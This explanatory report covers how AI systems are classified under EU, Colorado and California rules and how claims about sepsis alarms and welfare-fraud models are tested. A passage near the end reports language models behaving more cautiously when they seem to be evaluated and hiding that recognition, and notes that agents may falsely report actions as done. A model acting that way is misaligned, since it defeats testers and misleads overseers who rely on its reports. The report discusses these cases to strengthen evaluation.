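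The deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if the harm occurs. It then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. Many of these deployers must already carry out an assessment under data protection law. The omnibus lets them refer to that assessment or copy in the relevant parts, and the Commission's AI Office must supply a questionnaire template.

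### Later dates and draft guidelines

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for regulated products. The omnibus moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Parliament and Council said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that keeping the original dates would therefore have made compliance unjustifiably expensive.

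Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that has sold even one unit of a system before then can keep selling the unchanged model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines explaining the classification rules by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court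 of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but national enforcers will probably start from them.

### The two examples under EU rules

A European version of the benefits agency would be both the provider and the deployer of its fraud model, since its own staff built it. Annex III lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The Annex's exception for fraud detection, reproduced in SpringLex (2024), an online copy of the law, applies only to credit scoring. The fraud model would probably be high-risk even if it leaves eligibility to the investigators, because one of the European Commission's draft examples, software that flags benefit applications for a human investigator, is almost identical. The Commission classes that software as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal.

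The model would remain high-risk under the Act even if the agency described the score as preparatory work for the investigator, because the model profiles claimants. It would also remain high-risk if a caseworker read every claim with the score displayed beside the file, whereas under the US federal memoranda officials would then have to judge how far the decision rests on the score. The agency must also carry out an Article 27 assessment. However, if the model is in use before 2 December 2027 and its design does not change, the agency has until August 2030 to comply, and it will have scored several hundred thousand more claims by then.

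The sepsis alarm is high-risk under Annex I. It is medical software, and EU medical-device law puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that generally needs an outside assessment. The alarm therefore qualifies as a product in its own right, whether or not it is a safety component. Annex III includes the ranking of patients in emergency departments, but the Commission's draft limits that example to tools that perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis, and the alarm estimates the probability of a disease.

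Because the alarm is high-risk only through product law, the legal duties that apply to it start eight months after those for the fraud model, and the hospital doesn't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. If the alarm performs worse for one ethnic group, it is up to the vendor, through its own risk management, and the outside assessor of the device to detect the problem.

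### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024, but it never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports a postponement from February to 30 June 2026, a federal legal challenge and heavy criticism from industry. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189.

Colorado's new law drops the term "high-risk" AI and instead covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026), the technology must process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, and the decisions concern areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and essential government services. Goodwin's *Colorado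 Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the legislature removed the duty to conduct impact assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reported in May that the law would take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delayed it.

Under Colorado's amended AI law, people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, get a human to reconsider. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries most likely to use the tools it covers are exempt. Individuals can't sue under the law, so its reach will depend on the state's attorney general, who alone can enforce it and must write rules before it takes effect.

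### California's significant decisions

Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) apply only when a business relies much more heavily on the technology. They cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The technology must also make a "significant decision" about a consumer, in areas that include employment, finance, housing and education. Consumers can opt out in some contexts, and they can ask how a business used the technology to decide about them, according to the National Law Review.

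A business falls outside the rules if a person is genuinely involved in the decision. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, that person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves every recommendation without reading it would not meet this standard.

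StateScoop reports that the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) deleted all references to artificial intelligence from its rules on automated decision-making after the governor and industry groups urged it not to overregulate. One commenter feared that companies would then call their software "AI" to escape the rules. The CPPA replied that the definition covers any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI. California's rules are broader than the EU's on this point. If a lender automatically refuses everyone who earns less than $30,000, that can qualify as automated decision-making in California, but the EU's AI Act doesn't count it as AI because the lender is using a fixed rule that people wrote.

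### What triggers each set of rules

Suppose an employer uses software to score job applicants, and a recruiter reads each file, looks at the score and decides whom to interview. In the EU the software is high-risk because it profiles applicants and recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. In Colorado the answer depends on whether the score materially influences the recruiter. California's rules don't cover the employer if the recruiter understands the score, weighs it against the rest of the file and can overrule it.

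| | EU, Annex I | EU, Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector | Products under listed safety laws | Eight areas | Areas such as housing, work and insurance | Areas such as housing, work and finance |
| Function | Product or safety component | A specific listed use | Output used in a consequential decision | Takes the place of a human decision |
| Reliance on the output | Not part of the test | Low influence can exempt a system that doesn't profile people | Must materially influence the decision | Must decide without real human involvement |
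| Severity of harm | Product law requires an outside assessment | Legislators judged it when writing the list; low risk can exempt | Assumed from the type of decision | Assumed from the type of decision |
| Who classifies first | Provider | Provider | The companies concerned | The business using the tool |

The EU and Colorado both use "material influence" to decide which systems are high-risk. The EU treats a system on its list as high-risk unless the provider documents a reason it is not, whereas Colorado treats a system as high-risk only if it influences the decision enough. The EU's approach should therefore capture more systems when the evidence is unclear.

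In all four columns, the party that would bear the duties is the first to classify the system. It knows the system best, but it also saves money by deciding that the rules don't apply. The EU has the provider classify the system before it reaches the market, when nobody has yet seen how staff will use it. A business that applies California's test can look at how its reviewers actually work, and an investigator can do the same afterwards.

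### How often people can't classify a system

The first large attempt to apply the EU categories was appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), in which researchers at the German AI initiative assessed 106 systems from companies, using the draft texts then under negotiation. They found 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and couldn't decide on the other 40 per cent, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent. The difficult cases included critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product law. They arose partly from the wording of the drafts and partly because some systems came with too little information, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. The data predate the Article 6(3) exemption and come mainly from industry.

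*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a later study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, had fewer unclear cases. Researchers took the riskiest use of AI at each of 628 German start-ups and classified it using legal expertise, a language model and manual checks. They couldn't settle 69 cases, or 11 per cent. Of the other 559, 142 (about a quarter) were high-risk. Counting all 69 unsettled cases as high-risk would raise the share to only 34 per cent. The final text of the Act may be easier to apply than the drafts, but the two studies' samples differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

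Both of those studies relied on specialists, whereas many providers will leave classification to product managers and engineers. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) describes a test of a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions. The 78 participants worked at a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used the tool on a real project while researchers watched, and the other 67 used it alone. Among those 67, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of the 21 named the question about whether product law required an outside assessment. Only half of the observed users who answered felt confident using the tool without help.

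The study measured difficulty and has no overall error rate, though the researchers saw several people misclassify systems because they considered possible misuses instead of the intended use. Some errors would be hard for employees to notice. For example, "safety component" had different meanings in the AI Act and the machinery law, so an engineer who knew the machinery law could confidently give the wrong answer. The 2026 omnibus rewrote the definition and moved machinery to address both problems. Six of the 67 participants opened the contact details for an expert, even though participants rated access to one highly.

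### Lists and open definitions

The usual objection to a list is that it misses harms its writers didn't foresee or chose to leave out. For example, the EU list includes AI that prices health insurance, but the European Commission reads the entry as excluding AI that assesses whether a claim is valid or how much to pay. A private insurer could therefore use software outside the high-risk category to help refuse payment for an operation, while a public authority using similar software for a health benefit would have to meet all the high-risk requirements. Colorado's test applies to insurance decisions in general, so it could cover the insurer's software without an amendment, unless one of the law's exemptions applied.

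The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses without a new Act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. But a new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and be at least as risky as those already listed, so an entirely new area would need new legislation. The insurance gap is within an existing area, so the Commission could close it if it found the risk high enough. The list also lets most companies see quickly that their systems are not on it.

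Open definitions adapt more easily, but they give companies a reason to describe their tools as less influential than they are. In California, a business can avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether that reviewer really weighs the evidence. The principal-basis test for US federal agencies raises the same difficulty.

California and Colorado, which use open tests, have tried to meet this objection by specifying what counts. California sets three conditions for human involvement, which are stricter than simply requiring that a person be involved, and Colorado's attorney general can define terms by regulation. The EU's list doesn't avoid the problem either, since Article 6(3) also contains an open test. However, the EU offers stronger protection by barring exemptions for systems that profile people and by keeping a public register of claimed exemptions.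 An authority or a journalist can at least use the register to find systems whose providers have claimed an exemption. Neither state appears to require anything similar, so a regulator there may first learn of a wrongly exempted tool when someone it has harmed complains.

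## Testing whether a system works as claimed

Once a law or policy selects a system for checking, someone has to test whether it does what its maker claims. The statistics are mostly old and simple. The harder tasks are finding out what really happened to the people in the test data and deciding, before seeing the results, what counts as a pass.

### Choosing a measure that fits the claim

The invented sepsis alarm came with claims that it catches at least 80 per cent of patients who develop sepsis and that at least one alert in four is correct. Statisticians call the share of cases caught the sensitivity, and the share of alerts that are correct the positive predictive value, or precision. A tester has to measure both, because a vendor can catch more cases by lowering the alert threshold and accepting more false alerts.

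Vendors and researchers often quote the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The AUC is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't reflect how rare the disease is. Suppose 3 per cent of 10,000 patients develop sepsis, and an alarm catches 80 per cent of them while wrongly alerting for 10 per cent of the rest. It produces 240 correct alerts and 970 false ones, so about one in five is correct.

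The result also depends on what the tester counts. Epic Systems, a US company that supplies many hospitals with electronic records, sells a sepsis model that scores each patient every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied its second version on 31,951 hospital stays around Boston while it ran without showing its scores to staff. When they judged each stay by its highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts per true one.

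Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting by stay inflates the result. For patients with sepsis, this method uses only scores from the eight hours before onset and ignores earlier false alarms. It may still suit a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch. But if a vendor claims that one alert in four is correct, the tester should count alerts.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent), even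 though it raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7 per cent of the cases.

Much of the gap came from how each side defined the outcome. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis partly from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model tested this way can get credit for predicting what a doctor already suspects. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over the onset and timing of sepsis. The Michigan figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants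 to know whether the alarm will give staff new information.

An editorial published with the study warned that a model that works in one place or period may fail in another, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Later tests support that warning. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same visits.

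The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have caught far fewer cases than it expected. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged visits involved sepsis.

The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, and so excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour. At Michigan this removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases. With those patients counted as missed, the alarm caught about 42 per cent of Michigan's cases.

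*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) measured how a model's results change with the definition of sepsis alone. It compared one set of scores, from 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, with three established definitions. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition that the hospitals had used to train the model, a threshold that caught 82 per cent of cases also produced many false alarms, and only 11 per cent of the visits it flagged were sepsis cases. This model would fall far short of meeting both of the invented vendor's claims.

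### When nobody learns the outcome

At the benefits agency, investigators examine the 2,000 held claims but none of the other 98,000. The agency therefore knows that 60 per cent of its holds were justified, but it doesn't know how much fraud it paid out on, so it can't tell from its records that the model caught only 30 per cent of all fraud.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, so, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), nobody can assess how accurate people or machines are on the unlabelled cases. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes other fraud systems with the opposite gap, where operators never verify the cases they flag but fraud in the cases they let through eventually comes to light.

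In medicine, treatment decisions can hide the outcome a system is meant to predict. If doctors end life support because they expect no recovery, nobody can learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predictions about neurological recovery, therefore applies the usual measures to patients whose outcome is certain and relies on experts' estimates for the others.

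Another approach is to estimate the missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes are known. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that this requires assuming the earlier decision depended only on information in the data. The assumption fails if, for example, investigators picked files because of something they noticed but didn't record. The estimate would be especially weak for the fraud model, because every investigated claim scored higher than every uninvestigated one.

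A random sample avoids that assumption. Suppose investigators check a random 1,000 of the 98,000 unheld claims and find 29 frauds. The 95 per cent interval for the fraud rate among unheld claims is then about 1.9 to 3.9 per cent, or 1,800 to 3,900 missed frauds. The model caught another 1,200, so the agency can estimate that it catches between 24 and 40 per cent of all fraud. The check takes investigators' time and intrudes on people nobody suspected, though the agency could still pay their claims as usual during the check.

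### Fixing the pass mark and reporting uncertainty

The tester should write down the measure, the score threshold and the pass mark before seeing any results. If a tester tries 20 independent measures, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless system by luck, the system has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least one. Trying several thresholds also makes a lucky pass more likely. A hospital can use one set of records to choose an alarm's threshold, but it should test the alarm on another set, because the chosen threshold will partly fit chance patterns in the first.

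The rule for passing should allow for sample size. On stored records, the sepsis model caught 510 of 600 cases, or 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 82 to 88 per cent. The whole interval is above the claimed 80 per cent. If the model had caught 51 of 60 cases, the rate would still be 85 per cent, but the interval would run from 76 to 94 per cent and the tester couldn't confirm the claim. Diakopoulos notes that strong audits also state their thresholds and the limits of their samples.

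### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

US employment law has the best-known threshold for differences in outcomes between groups. It uses the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under hiring guidelines from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of "adverse impact". New York City later based its audits of hiring software on the impact ratio.

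To apply the test to benefits, suppose the agency lowers the threshold in one district, and the model then holds 320 of 2,000 claims. In group A, 1,080 of 1,200 claims clear without a hold (90 per cent). In group B, 600 of 800 do (75 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.75 / 0.90 = 0.83, which passes. Yet the model holds group B's claims 2.5 times as often as group A's (25 per cent compared with 10 per cent).

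Both figures are correct, but the rule compares only rates of favourable outcomes, so a system can hardly fail it when unfavourable outcomes are rare. In the earlier example of a federal agency, honest claimants from a minority group were three times as likely as others to have a claim held. But 98.3 per cent of them cleared, compared with 99.4 per cent of the others, so the ratio was 0.99 and the system would pass.

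The usual formula for the uncertainty works on the logarithm of the ratio. If R is the ratio, p is each group's rate and n is the number of claims in it, then:

SE = √[ (1 − p_A) / (n_A × p_A) + (1 − p_B) / (n_B × p_B) ]

95% interval = R × e^(−1.96 × SE) to R × e^(+1.96 × SE)

For the district, SE = √(0.1/1,080 + 0.25/600) = 0.0226, so the interval runs from 0.797 to 0.871. The lower end is just under 0.8, so the tester can't rule out that the true ratio fails. With a tenth of the sample and the same ratio of 0.83, the interval would run from 0.72 to 0.96. Both intervals are entirely below 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The formula treats claims as independent, so the interval will be too narrow if many come from the same households.

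The EEOC's own text allows for these difficulties. A gap that passes the four-fifths test can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a gap that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers. A report that gives only "0.83, pass" is therefore incomplete.

Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission sent a proposal to rescind the decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action on the guidelines' interpretive parts in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but the commission had not issued a final rule when the article appeared.

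### Why fairness measures conflict

The impact ratio doesn't account for whether the holds were justified, but two other common tests do. A score is calibrated across groups if it means the same in each, so that half of the claims scored at 50 per cent are fraudulent whichever group the claimant belongs to. Error rates are equal if, in every group, honest claimants have the same chance of a hold and fraudulent claims have the same chance of being missed. When the groups' true fraud rates (their base rates) differ, a model generally can't pass both tests.

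Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scores every claim at either 50 per cent or zero and holds those at 50. In a group with 200 frauds per 1,000 claims, 400 claims must score 50 per cent, so the model holds 200 of the 800 honest claims, or 25 per cent. In a group with 100 frauds per 1,000, it holds 100 of the 900 honest claims, or 11 per cent. To equalise those rates, the agency would have to let the same score correspond to different fraud rates in the two groups. Calibration and equal rates are compatible only if the groups have the same fraud rate or the model makes no mistakes.

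### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check model picked out welfare applications for investigation using 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. City staff trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Data protection law barred the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the model using totals that the city calculated for it. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice.

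The first version looks fair or unfair depending on the measure:

| Lighthouse Reports' measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

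The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the measure in the second row and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 47 per cent of Dutch applicants carried the "investigation worthy" label, so the base rates differed. Caseworkers assigned those labels, and their own bias may account for part of the difference.

The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern and were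 more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, data scientists reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could identify which applications to investigate better than a staff member could.

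In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. An employee checked each flag before any investigation, and a different employee made the final decision on the benefit. The bias had reversed, with women 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model flagged more people than intended and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. By contrast, the city wrote on its openresearch.amsterdam project page that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

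"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's findings on bias. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half men and half women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The formula for the impact ratio would give a 95 per cent interval of about 0.93 to 1.62 for women's relative risk of being wrongly flagged, which includes 1, the value for no difference. The real counts may have been more decisive, but a pilot of this size can easily miss a moderate bias or suggest one that isn't there.

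Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low for live applications, which would explain the excess flags but not the reversal. The bias measures can't all be equal across groups when base rates differ, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the trade-off when it argues that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another.

The alderman in charge stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. No test on a sample could have provided that certainty. The city went back to the caseworkers' process, which hadn't met that condition either.

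### Failures too rare to see

Some claims are about failures that a tester hopes never to see. If the hospital sends 300 test alerts and all of them reach a nurse, the failure rate could still be above zero, but the tester can calculate the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with that result.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

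(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which differs from the approximation mainly in small samples. After 300 alerts without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

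The rule assumes that the trials are independent, have the same chance of failure and resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that the tester notices every failure. Sending 30,000 alerts over the same network on one quiet night, for example, would be closer to a single trial than to 30,000. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the point about unnoticed failures in medicine, where a reader who sees "no serious adverse effects" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

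The safety of automated vehicles is difficult to prove by road testing alone. Human drivers in the US have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated vehicle does no worse, its developer would need about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 200 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance.

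The assumptions are also hard to meet on the road. Miles driven on a dry motorway are weak evidence of how a car will perform in a snowy city, and miles driven before a major software update may no longer count. Developers can measure more common events sooner, such as injury crashes, but they have to assume that a car with fewer injury crashes will also kill fewer people. Simulation can test a car in millions of rare situations, but the results are useful only if the simulated car and road users behave like real ones.

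### Watching for drift

A system can pass a good test and still get worse later, because patients, claimants, staff habits or the software change. Dutta and colleagues checked for this by calculating the sepsis model's accuracy every week from March to August 2024, and found no drift. A small hospital would struggle to do this because it has too few alerts. If it gets 100 alerts a month and the underlying rate of correct alerts is 25 per cent, chance alone will move the monthly figure between about 17 and 33 per cent. A single month at 20 per cent could therefore be chance, but 20 per cent over a year of 1,200 alerts would be clear evidence of a decline. Staff can spot some problems sooner by monitoring the inputs, such as the number of patients without a recent blood count.

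The system can also change the outcomes used to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make some false alarms look correct. An alert may also lead to early treatment that prevents sepsis, which would make a useful alert look false. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed significantly after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. Running both versions without showing clinicians the alerts would have been a better test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

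Retraining can build such errors into the next model. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* simulated a fraud system that was retrained every month on the assumption that everything the previous model had flagged was fraud. Only the first round of training used clean labels. After that, honest people wrongly flagged by one model were labelled as fraud in the training data for the next. The benefits agency could guard against this by training only on investigators' findings and by continuing to check a random sample of the claims it has not held.

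### General-purpose models and agents

The fraud model does one job, so a tester can sample the kind of claims it will process. A general-purpose language model has no single set of cases to sample, because one customer may use it to translate letters and another to advise on benefits. The tester has to choose a use, and the result applies only to that use.

A language model may also behave differently when it is being tested. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) describes an experiment by Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, in which researchers gave leading models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when the user seemed to work at an AI company, the answers tended to be more cautious and the reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that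 they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the effect harder to detect. Such differences in behaviour undermine the rule of three, because 30,000 clean trials are weak evidence if the model can distinguish them from real work.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that testers need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't "think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reviewing random real interactions doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. A tester could use records of real use to measure common errors and staged tests to look for rare and dangerous ones. Comparing the two on similar tasks would also help show whether the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

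Agents carry out a series of actions on their own, so their errors can accumulate. Suppose the benefits agency replaced its fraud model with an agent that reads the claim, searches other government records, writes to the claimant and places the hold. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a task of 20 steps goes entirely right about 82 per cent of the time, and one of 100 steps about 37 per cent. But agents can also detect and correct their own mistakes, so testers have to run whole tasks rather than multiply the success rates of single steps. They should run each task several times, because the agent may take a different route each time. They should also check the agency's records afterwards, because an agent may report that it has released a payment when no money has gone out.

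## Building a reasoned case from the evidence

Test results describe how a system performed on particular cases, but a hospital has to decide whether an alarm is safe enough for its own wards. In the earlier example, the sepsis model caught 85 per cent of cases on stored records, but at the hospital that bought it, a nurse reached only 30 of the next 100 sepsis patients in time. Before the hospital relies on the 85 per cent figure, someone has to explain why it should hold on these wards and why it is good enough, given what else is known about them. An assurance case sets out that explanation so that others can check it. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is about safety.

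*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) notes that developers generally can't measure risk in a model directly. They can count errors, but errors differ in their consequences. A car that misreads a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than one that misreads it as 70, but each error counts as one mistake in an accuracy score.

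### The parts of a case

An assurance case breaks a top claim about a system in a stated setting into smaller claims that evidence can support. It must also explain why the smaller claims, if true, would be enough to establish the top one, and list any assumptions. Some methods add "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. Any defeater that the evidence doesn't resolve stays in the case as a residual risk.

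In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) built an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. In an emergency, the system diverts the beam into a large graphite block. One claim is that the block will absorb the beam safely, and its defeater is that a very dense beam could overheat the block. The researchers answer that the block can take the heat of a full beam and always cools down before the next one. As evidence for the cooling, they cite a procedure that stops any experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.

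### From nuclear plants to machine learning

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*. According to the consultancy NCC Group (2026), British workplace safety law consisted until the mid-1970s of detailed rules that lawmakers had added after accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set goals and let companies choose how to meet them, so companies needed a way to show that they had done so. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal argument to give safety cases an explicit structure, and developed ways to diagram them. New defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK now need a safety case before they can be approved.

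AMLAS, the York method that Hawkins and colleagues describe, adapts safety cases to machine learning. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
2. Translate them into requirements that developers can measure on the model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify it on data kept apart for the purpose.
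6. Install it in the wider system and test it there.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence.

The second stage is easy to get wrong. A car maker might require its software to locate pedestrians correctly from 50 metres away. Hawkins and colleagues show how developers could turn this into a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian must be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit. If that is the wrong rule for safe braking, a model can pass every later test and still be dangerous. For the third stage, they cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 per cent of the training data came from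 men. Its developers should have set a requirement for the balance of the sexes before collecting the data.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the whole system's safety requirements as given, an explicit assumption in its argument that a wider safety case has to justify. Hawkins and colleagues wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it suits a sepsis alarm better than a general-purpose language model. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose that frontier developers write safety cases too, and *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates for problems such as evaluating a system when nobody knows the right answers.

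UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, sets criteria for judging a safety case but doesn't prescribe a design process. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced that the standard had been extended to lorries. The standard lists topics that anyone writing a safety case has to consider, including roadside infrastructure and support services if the vehicle's safety depends on them. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), which examined a draft, a company that claims its vehicle perceives its surroundings well enough has to report at least how often the vehicle misses real objects and how often it detects objects that aren't there. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly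 not sufficient".

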